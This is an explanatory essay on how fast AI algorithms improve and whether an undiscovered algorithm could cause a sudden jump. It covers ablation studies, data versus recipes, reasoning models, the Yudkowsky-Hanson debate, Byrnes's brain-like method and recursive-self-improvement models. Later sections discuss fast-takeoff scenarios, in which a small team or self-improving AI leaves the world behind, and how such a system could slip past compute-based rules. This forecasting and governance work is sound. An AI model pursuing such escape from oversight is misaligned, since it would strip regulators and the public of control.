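Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested individual inventions using ablation. They trained a small modern transformer, then replaced one component at a time with an older version. The components included the optimizer, which updates the parameters, and the way the network represents word order. Most of the newer components saved less than half the compute.

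The modern transformer with all its improvements needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Including other researchers' estimates for changes that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, such as better training data, brings the total to less than 100. But the rate in the 2024 study implies a reduction by a factor of about 22,000 over roughly a decade.

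Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the scale of the experiments. They trained LSTMs of up to about 20 million parameters and transformers of up to about 29 million, and compared how quickly each design improved with more compute. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

The part of the error that training can remove falls in proportion to C^−0.067 for LSTMs and C^−0.093 for transformers, where C is the compute. The factor by which a transformer reduces the compute needed to match an LSTM therefore grows as the LSTM's compute to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in that compute. A transformer with components from around 2017 improved with scale almost as fast as the modern one, so the later design changes seem to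 help about as much at any size.

The researchers then extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute budget of a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Reduction in compute needed | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between network size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6× | 12% |

The total is about 3,360×. Because the factors multiply, each factor's share is based on its logarithm. The better balance comes from Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 DeepMind finding that developers had been making their networks too large for the amount of data, which they could correct without a new kind of network.

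### One invention, many years of gains

If this analysis is right, the transformer was a single invention whose benefits arrived gradually. Companies got more out of it each year because the compute used to train notable models grew by about 4.1× a year. Gundlach and colleagues put the transformer's advantage over LSTMs at about 77× at the compute scale of 2017, which equals roughly four years of progress at 3× a year.

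The transformer would look like a bigger jump if earlier progress had been slower. If compute requirements had been falling by less than about 1.5× a year before 2017, a gain of 77× would have equaled more than ten years of progress at that rate and would count as a moderate discontinuity. The 2024 study found markedly slower progress before 2017 than after. But few earlier models had usable data, and splitting the period at other years gave a much smaller difference.

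Much of this depends on extrapolating far beyond the experiments, which used at most around 10¹⁸ FLOP, over 10,000 times less than the budget in the table. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25%, while still matching the results at 10¹⁶ FLOP, moves the total from 3,360× to as little as 485× or as much as 35,860×. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers, and LSTMs might scale better with the same attention.

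Gundlach and colleagues also show that the rate of progress depends on the method used for comparison. They consider a series of increasingly large transformers with mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each token. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, because the models are always about twice as efficient as those. A graph of algorithmic progress could therefore keep rising for years after people had stopped finding better algorithms.

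A method that helps mainly at large scale is also easy to overlook, because a test on a small network might show no benefit, or even a loss. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a group at the University of Chicago reviewed past advances and found that the largest ones needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

### Better data or better methods?

Researchers count some gains from better training data as algorithmic progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the effects of data and algorithms. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They trained small models using combinations of these recipes and texts, with at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions.

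Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text had the same effect as using 12 times as much compute, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much. The 2019 text came only from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. For the 2025 text, the compilers started with a far larger part of the web and used a trained program to select the pages most likely to help a model learn.

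With both changes together, efficiency grew about 1.57× a year, or 15× in six years. This is well below the usual estimate of 3× a year. Patel and Han give several possible reasons. For example, their models may have been too small to benefit from some newer methods, and they chose only one recipe and one collection for each year.

Gundlach and colleagues had allowed at most a factor of 3 for better data, so the two studies disagree widely. The choice of test may explain part of the difference. The Pile, a collection that included scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, scored worse than the older Reddit-based text, probably because the questions were in ordinary English prose. A test of programming or law might have ranked them differently.

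Patel and Han also expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have room to learn from nearly everything. And many changes to the recipes were valuable because they kept large training runs from failing, which small experiments cannot measure. Patel and Han's results are therefore weak evidence about the largest models. But if data explains even half of the measured progress, people have been finding better algorithms considerably more slowly than the usual estimates suggest.

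### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Developers use reinforcement learning to train such models to work through a problem at length before answering. If a new method can cause a sudden jump in ability, this one seems a likely candidate.

A single test can't reliably show whether progress was sudden, because steady progress can look like a leap. On the scale in the 2025 study, a model of ability C has an expected score of σ(α(C − D)) on a test of difficulty D, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and α is larger if the questions are all about equally hard. The ability of the best models rose by about 0.55 points a year. Suppose their ability passes D in the middle of a year. Their score then rises from 10% to 90% during that year if α is 8, but only from 43% to 57% if α is 1.

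Combining many tests reduces this problem. On the combined scale, the best models improved by 0.352 points a year before April 2024 and 0.689 points a year afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. Epoch AI now publishes a version of this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the acceleration from April 2024 at about 90%. Both figures describe a continuous trend that became steeper, not a sudden jump.

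Even the acceleration is uncertain. Ho and colleagues had decided to count an acceleration only if the pace at least doubled, and the 1.95× increase falls just short. When they tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average. However, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found a similar change in the length of the tasks that AI can complete. That length had been doubling about every seven months, and in 2024 the doubling time may have fallen to four months.

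April 2024 was five months before the first reasoning models came out, so if that date is accurate, they can't explain the whole change. They probably explain much of what followed, since every model that set a new record on the scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

The first of these models was only a small jump. The best earlier model in the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 1.81 in June 2024, and o1-mini scored 2.16 three months later. That gain of 0.35 would have taken a year at the earlier rate, so o1-mini was about nine months ahead of the trend. The jump was larger when measured in compute. Anson Ho and a co-author estimated in 2025 that reasoning improved models as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would, which is about two years of progress at 3× a year. That estimate leaves out the extra computation a reasoning model uses for every answer.

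Like the transformer, reasoning may have needed scale to be useful. In the Epoch AI article, Ho suggests that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time. If so, a researcher who thought of the idea in 2019 would have gained little from trying it.

### How the record can mislead

Whether a jump appears in the record can depend on how one extends the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a huge steamship from the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if one assumes that ships had been growing by a constant percentage each year, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if that percentage had been rising.

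The choice of measure matters as much. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess, Go and shogi with a single method, and some people consider it a discontinuity in the range of games one system could master. AI Impacts has not investigated whether anyone had previously tried to improve on that measure. If hardly anyone had, a large jump would not be surprising, because a first serious attempt can easily break the record.

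Broad measures can also miss advances. A new method that suddenly gave AI systems one important skill would barely move an average of 38 tests. Estimates based on training compute miss other kinds of improvement, such as teaching a language model to follow instructions, which makes it far more useful but doesn't reduce the compute needed for pre-training.

The record also contains only algorithms that someone has found. A family of algorithms may have hardly improved in decades because the best method is already known, or because nobody has thought of a better one. Mathematicians can seldom prove which. For example, nothing in the long history of multiplication before 1960 suggested that Karatsuba's method existed.

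## Should forecasters expect a sudden advance from an undiscovered algorithm?

The most important AI inventions of the past decade each seem to have been worth only a few years of ordinary progress when they appeared, but some writers expect a much bigger jump from an undiscovered algorithm. AI Impacts considers jumps worth more than about ten years of progress rare in any technology. If better methods normally reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3 a year, a ten-year jump in AI would require a single invention that reduces it by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. At 10× a year, which Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses is the true pace, the factor would be 10 billion.

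The case for expecting a sudden advance from an undiscovered algorithm assumes that intelligence comes from a compact general method, that this method needs little compute, and that researchers can quickly turn a weak version into a powerful one. A forecaster can accept the first assumption and reject the others.

### Simple principles and sudden breakthroughs

In *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) examined the first premise. They call intelligence intelligible to the extent that efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple principles, as in physics. The AI pioneer John McCarthy thought such algorithms might. He joked that human-level AI could take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the engineering project coming after the breakthroughs. The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby instead compared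 the mind to a Swiss army knife, a set of tools that evolved for separate tasks.

Salamon and her co-authors argue that if McCarthy was right, human-level AI will probably come from a conceptual breakthrough, with little warning. Progress will be gradual if the mind is instead a collection of tricks, because researchers will have to find them one at a time.

Salamon and colleagues found evidence both that intelligence rests on simple principles and that it rests on many special-purpose tricks. Brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species, which suggests that evolution could make animals cleverer by adding more of the same tissue. More copies of a special-purpose trick would not have this effect. But people are excellent at seeing and navigating and struggle with long mental arithmetic, so some human abilities may be old special skills put to new uses.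 AI research had also advanced both through general methods, such as Bayesian networks, and through special tricks, such as the formula Google used to rank web pages. Salamon and colleagues concluded that the evidence only weakly favoured simple principles.

Language models have since made the first premise more plausible. A short training program can produce a system that writes essays, computer code and proofs. But these abilities appeared over several years, as companies used more compute and made many improvements to the original design. Intelligence could therefore follow from simple principles without arriving suddenly.

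### Yudkowsky and Hanson

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this question on Hanson's blog in 2008. Yudkowsky expected a small group to find a few deep insights and build an AI that could improve its own design, soon leaving the rest of the world far behind. One of his main examples was the human brain, which differs little in design from a chimpanzee's, even though only humans have built cities and rockets.

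Hanson replied that most innovation consists of many small improvements. In his view, a mind is powerful mainly because it contains a huge number of useful tools and facts, which no single insight can supply. Companies also copy, buy and sell improvements, so a project that invents one improvement still depends on others for the rest. He therefore thought it very unlikely that one small team could outpace the whole economy.

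The chimpanzee comparison is weaker evidence for a sudden advance than it looks. AI Impacts points out that evolution was not selecting for science or engineering, so those abilities could have risen suddenly even if the traits it was selecting for did not. Humans may also owe much of their success to language, which lets one person's discovery spread to others.

Neither man's view fully matches what has happened since. Large companies with enormous budgets built the leading systems, and several of those systems have stayed close in capability, as Hanson would have expected. But the systems learned from text through a general method instead of having programmers enter their knowledge piece by piece. That fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on design better.

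### Byrnes's undiscovered core

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) gives a more recent version of the argument. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks that language models will never be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. People can do this, so some algorithm can. He expects researchers to find a different method, closer to the brain's, that will lead to superintelligence with very little compute or further work.

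His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and he believes it is essentially one learning algorithm that starts from random connections. Nobody knows how it works. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of incompatible theories, but none has led to an impressive program. Humans later used the same brain design that evolved on the African savannah to invent farming and computers, so he concludes that the algorithm must be very general.

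Byrnes guesses that training a human-level system this way would take about one gaming graphics card, or a thousandth of the compute developers were using for language models in 2022. He puts GPT-4's training compute at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a thousandth is 2 × 10²² FLOP. Spread over 10⁹ seconds of human life, that is 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain. Carlsmith's central figure would make the total 50 times larger, at 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand H100 chips at full speed could do that much computation in about 12 days, so many companies could use the method even if Byrnes's guess is much too low.

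The boldest premise is that the last stage would be quick. He estimates that once the new method does anything that looks like a step towards general intelligence, reaching superintelligence will take between 0 and 30 person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, puts the equivalent work at millions of person-years.

He expects such a difference because language models rely on imitation. They became useful early by copying human writing, but he thinks copying becomes less and less useful beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work out nearly everything for itself, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. Most of the difficulty would then be in getting it to human level. After that, its developers could make it larger and faster, and run many copies that share what they learn. These improvements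 would not require the AI to redesign itself, although he expects it could.

### Four objections and his replies

Byrnes considers the objection that if such a method existed, someone would have found it by now. He admits that valuable inventions which people could have made much earlier are rare, but gives a few examples, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. A problem can also stay unsolved for a long time and still have a short solution. The Riemann hypothesis has carried a million-dollar prize for decades, and its proof, if there is one, may be elegant. These examples show that a long search can miss something simple, but not that it usually does.

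Others expect language models to become superintelligent before any rival method is ready. He disagrees and says we should find out soon. Anyone who shares their expectation has little reason to accept the rest of his forecast.

Another objection is that a new method would be just another kind of machine learning, and so no particular cause for worry. He replies that kinds of machine learning can differ greatly in how performance improves with compute, as LSTMs and transformers do. That is true, but the transformer's advantage grew gradually as developers used more compute, so the example is better evidence that a new method could have a large advantage than that the advantage would appear suddenly.

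Finally, AI systems based on language models might discover the new method themselves, as one more step in automated research. Byrnes instead expects these systems to be useful tools for researchers, like search engines and programming software, and not to do research independently. He adds that he cares less about who or what makes the discovery than about what happens afterwards.

A short learning method can acquire any amount of complicated knowledge. Some sceptics overlook this difference between a method and what it learns when they doubt that a compact, efficient method for intelligent behaviour exists. They argue that recognising a cat requires knowledge of whiskers, fur, tails and the way animals move, and that planning and acting in the world presumably require far more. On this view, a new algorithm could remove some waste but not cut the compute the whole system needs by a factor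 of a hundred. But even with a short method, the learner needs enough experience to acquire the knowledge, and we can't infer from the method's length how much compute that takes.

### Would cruder versions come first?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, people will have built slightly worse ones that changed it nearly as much, because many people are trying to build such systems and can profit from partial success. In 2018 he forecast that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within one year. Even the slower doubling requires growth of 19% a year, several times the usual rate.

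A comment under Byrnes's essay applies this reasoning to a brain-like method. The commenter expects researchers to have an inefficient version first, one that needs perhaps 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime to match top experts. Someone would run it in a large data centre more than a year before anybody could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also combine it with language models, or train it to imitate people, to get useful results while it was still weak. The commenter notes that the core of language models is also simple enough to explain in about 30 pages, but that turning it into today's systems took years.

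AlphaZero is also a less favourable example than it seems. Chess and Go programs took many years to progress from the level of ordinary human players to that of the best. The commenter estimates from the training records of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-playing predecessor, that going from a skilled player to far beyond the world champion takes 30 to 300 times more compute. He expects general AI systems near the level of top human experts to gain about 1.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ) for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, they would need about 40,000 times more compute to make the same climb.

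Byrnes replies to Christiano that he can't think of anything that would slow the last stage down. The obstacle would have to let the method do impressive work yet keep it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. Lack of compute wouldn't slow it if the method needed only ten H100s, because companies already own data centres with 100,000 of them and could scale it up 10,000-fold at once. If researchers got stuck, he thinks they could look up the brain's remaining tricks in some 100,000 neuroscience papers.

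Whether the advance would be sudden depends largely on whether a partial version of the algorithm would do anything useful. Evolution suggests that it would, since nervous systems helped our ancestors survive long before any of them had human intelligence, and worms and jellyfish can learn with very simple nervous systems. But an artificial worm would attract little attention next to a language model, so a method could improve for years without affecting the economy. Byrnes is right that the public might not notice such progress, but the people working on it would be more likely to.

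### Do new methods need large experiments?

A researcher with one graphics card may not be able to tell that an idea is good, because some of the best ideas, such as the transformer, help much less in small networks. Companies therefore use a lot of compute for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 on final training runs, and the rest on experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

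If this pattern continues, a new method will probably come from a large company that tests it at increasing sizes and anticipates the advance. Byrnes replies, in a note added in July 2026, that language models have needed a long series of improvements because they depend so heavily on data and compute, and that a brain-like method would not. His reply is consistent, but it assumes that the method needs little data and compute, which nobody can check before finding it, and all the evidence on how AI advances happen comes from methods that people have already found.

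### Eleven arguments for a jump

AI Impacts collected eleven arguments that AI in particular will advance suddenly around the time it reaches human level, and replied to each.

| Argument for a jump | Reply |
|---|---|
| Humans achieve vastly more than other apes, after little extra evolution | Evolution was not selecting for those achievements |
| Slightly bigger brains seem to bring large gains, so more hardware might too | Developers would have added the hardware earlier if it were so useful |
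| AI that improves AI creates a feedback loop | Feedback loops are common and seldom run so far or so fast |
| Intelligence may depend on one simple algorithm, found in one step | People have invented many simple things, and jumps are still rare |
| Once one system exists, its owners can run a huge number of copies | The copies replace software that is only slightly worse |
| Finding and training a system takes more compute than running it, so its finders can run many copies | Again, the copies replace only slightly worse software |
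| The first example of a new technology may already be powerful | If the ability matters, people were probably already improving it by other means |
| AlphaZero mastered several games with one method | One case says little about the rest of AI |
| An AI that can replace a worker will already be far better at some parts of the job | People can use machines for those parts beforehand |
| A small improvement can cross a valuable threshold, as when a boat can first reach the next island | Developers will spend heavily to cross it, so value for money rises more smoothly |
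| AI that becomes slightly better than people could suddenly take over their work | People and tasks vary, so AI overtakes them at different times |

Several of the replies rely on the historical record. Almost any software is easy to copy and many inventions are simple, so if these features often caused jumps, the record would contain more jumps. A good argument for expecting a jump in AI has to rest on something unusual about AI. AI Impacts would find the single-algorithm argument compelling if someone gave a strong reason to think intelligence is simpler than other inventions and showed that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

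The replies about copying hold only if the new system is slightly better than the old one. As AI Impacts acknowledges, human-level software that appeared far ahead of its time could spread quickly over existing hardware. Copying can make a jump much larger, even though it cannot start one. The reply about hardware has a similar weakness, because developers could not have used extra chips for an algorithm that nobody knew.

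Even if forecasters reject all eleven arguments, a jump remains possible, at the low rate at which jumps occur in technology generally. AI Impacts found none of the arguments convincing but considers the question open.

### What forecasters can infer from ignorance

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's processing power at 10¹³ operations a second. He predicted that computers would match it by about 2010 and that this would lead to human-level AI. Supercomputers this powerful existed by 2008, but they had not led to human-level AI.

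*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) uses an imaginary conversation with Moravec to explain why his forecast failed. The arrival date of AGI depends on how fast computers improve, how fast researchers learn about intelligence, and how much compute an AI needs at each level of knowledge. Moravec had good data on the first, but the second is hard to measure and almost nothing is known about the third. A forecast is unreliable if any one of the three is unknown.

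Yudkowsky is nevertheless confident that a mind could run on less computation than the brain uses. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do most of its work in parallel, while a chip can perform billions of steps a second, one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but in general the reverse isn't true. He also estimates that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the physical minimum for its computation. These are good reasons to think a more efficient algorithm exists, but they don't indicate when it will be discovered, and Yudkowsky insists on the difference between possibility and probability.

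He was criticizing Cotra's forecast, which used reference points from biology. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* later judged that most of her disputed assumptions had held up well, but that transformative AI arriving as late as the 2050s no longer seemed plausible. Her forecast was apparently too late even though nobody had found an algorithm that needed radically less compute.

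Forecasters have to choose a probability for such a discovery and defend it, because "we cannot rule it out" is compatible with any probability above zero. A simple way is to assume the same chance of discovery every year. If that chance is p, the chance of at least one discovery in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, the chance over ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%.

| Chance each year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 25 years |
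|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 22% |
| 3% | 14% | 26% | 53% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 72% |

Small yearly chances add up, so someone who thinks a discovery is unlikely next year may still have to take it seriously over a career. But the table only converts a guess about the yearly chance into a guess about a longer period, so forecasters still need some basis for the yearly figure.

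Forecasters could estimate the chance of such an advance with a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for events that have not happened yet. After n years without the event, the rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) for the next year. AI research began in 1956, so 70 years without a discovery of this kind give 1/72, or 1.4%, for the next year and about 12% for the next ten. If we count only from AlexNet's victory in 2012, the chance over ten years rises to 40%. One could argue for either starting date, and also for counting the transformer as a discovery, which would raise the estimates further.

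Forecasters can also express their ignorance as a wide range for the compute that human-level AI requires. Suppose someone thinks that it could be anywhere from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ FLOP and gives each power of ten the same weight, 5%. A third of the probability then falls below the estimate for training Grok 4. Companies have already tried training runs of that size with the methods they have, so most of that third can only represent methods that nobody knows yet. How soon someone will find one is again a separate guess, so the estimate does not imply a one-in-three chance that somebody is about to build human-level AI.

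Some writers just state their odds. lsusr (2021), in *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2*, argues that AI has enough data and hardware but lacks a theory of how mammalian brains work. He sees a better than 50% chance that, once this theory is found, a start-up could build a superintelligence on hardware already for sale. He suspects that a handful of scientific papers could contain the core algorithm, but admits that this is "just gut instinct". If the algorithm needs more than that, he predicts that nobody will build superintelligence before 2121. A commenter objected that people could then use a different, simpler algorithm, since they don't have to copy the brain.

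Byrnes expects the new method in "probably 5 to 25 years", and adds that nobody knows. If that means an even chance within 15 years, the chance is about 4.5% a year. He bases the range partly on history. Language models went from almost nothing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, so a lot can change in five years, but many hard problems have taken more than 25.

A new method could replace language models without causing a sudden advance, as transformers replaced LSTMs, so the two events need separate odds. If there is a 10% chance of a new method within ten years, and one such method in five would cause a sudden advance, the chance of a sudden advance is 2%. Multiplying the probabilities of many premises as if they were independent can make the estimate too low. A method that turned out to be very simple and needed little compute, for example, would also be more likely to improve quickly.

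### Would automated research change the odds?

AI Impacts would take the feedback argument more seriously if quantitative models of the loop predicted very fast growth. Economists have now built some. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. In their main model, this happens if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

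(return to research) × (effect of AI ability on research) × (effect of better algorithms on AI ability) > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the last quantity at 6.5, from the relationship between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For AI to sustain an acceleration by itself, the middle quantity must then be greater than 1/6.5, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. They estimate from reports by AI engineers that the actual gain has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising. At 9%, the product of the three quantities is below 1, so AI speeds up research but can't sustain an acceleration by itself.

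The result depends heavily on figures that nobody has measured well. If algorithmic efficiency grows by 10× a year and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% is enough. If the true rate is only 1.57×, as Patel and Han found in small models, the threshold rises to roughly 40%. Research effort may also have grown faster than the rate used in the model. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had increased 100-fold in six months.

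Other economists have found faster growth under stronger assumptions. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth in their model becomes infinite within six years, which in reality would mean that it continued until some limit outside the model stopped it. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Phil Trammell argues that limits on working in parallel could delay such growth even after AI has taken over research. A thousand AI researchers can't finish a thousand-day project in one day if each experiment depends on the result of the last.

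These models describe a continuous series of improvements that come faster and faster, and none of them requires an undiscovered algorithm. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), complain that people have caused a lot of confusion by using the term "recursive self-improvement" for very different things. An accelerating series and a single great discovery would both surprise someone who expected the old trend to continue, but only the accelerating series would give people inside the companies much warning.

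Automated research may also favour small improvements over new methods. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making code run faster, and less with new network designs. They predict "growth spurts" that end when the parts AI can't improve become the bottleneck. For example, if two necessary steps use equal amounts of compute, reducing the compute for one to zero would only halve the total. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did the engineering well but gave up on good ideas too early, which would be a serious weakness in a search for a new paradigm.

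Better automated researchers could overcome this weakness and test far more ideas than people can, so automation probably raises the yearly chance of finding a new method. It also makes any given discovery a smaller jump relative to ordinary progress. If automation raised ordinary efficiency gains from 3× to 10× a year, an algorithm 1,000 times more efficient would equal three years of progress instead of more than six. Very capable AI would also already exist when the algorithm was found.

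### Rules based on training compute

Governments have found training compute convenient to regulate, because large training runs need huge data centres that are hard to hide. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The system that Byrnes imagines would use one five-hundredth as much. He estimates that tens of thousands of people and organisations worldwide could train one, so knowing where the large data centres are would help governments only slightly.

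Ordinary progress also weakens a fixed limit on compute, but more slowly. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, it takes a little over six years to fall by a factor of 1,000, which gives governments time to lower the limit. After a sudden discovery, they might have no time. A limit low enough to cover a few graphics cards would also affect universities, hospitals and people who play computer games.

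This is why some proposals would restrict research as well as hardware. A draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in 2025 would limit the size of training runs and prohibit certain research into more efficient algorithms. Byrnes wants more time before anyone builds such a system, but he thinks controls of this kind would fail. In his view, the dangerous work is researchers experimenting with toy models and publishing the results online. He recalls that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, that it spread anyway, and that a court then ruled the restrictions unconstitutional.

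He also worries that campaigns against language models help the researchers who are trying to replace them, since those researchers can present their work as the safer alternative. Limits on compute could have a similar effect by giving companies a stronger reason to look for methods that need less of it, though most companies already have a strong reason because chips and electricity are expensive.

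If the first versions of a new method are crude and need large data centres, limits on compute would still restrain the first developers, perhaps for a year or more. lsusr similarly argues that if the brain's algorithm ran badly on ordinary chips and needed a great many of them, governments might be able to control it as they control nuclear weapons. He considers that possible but unlikely.
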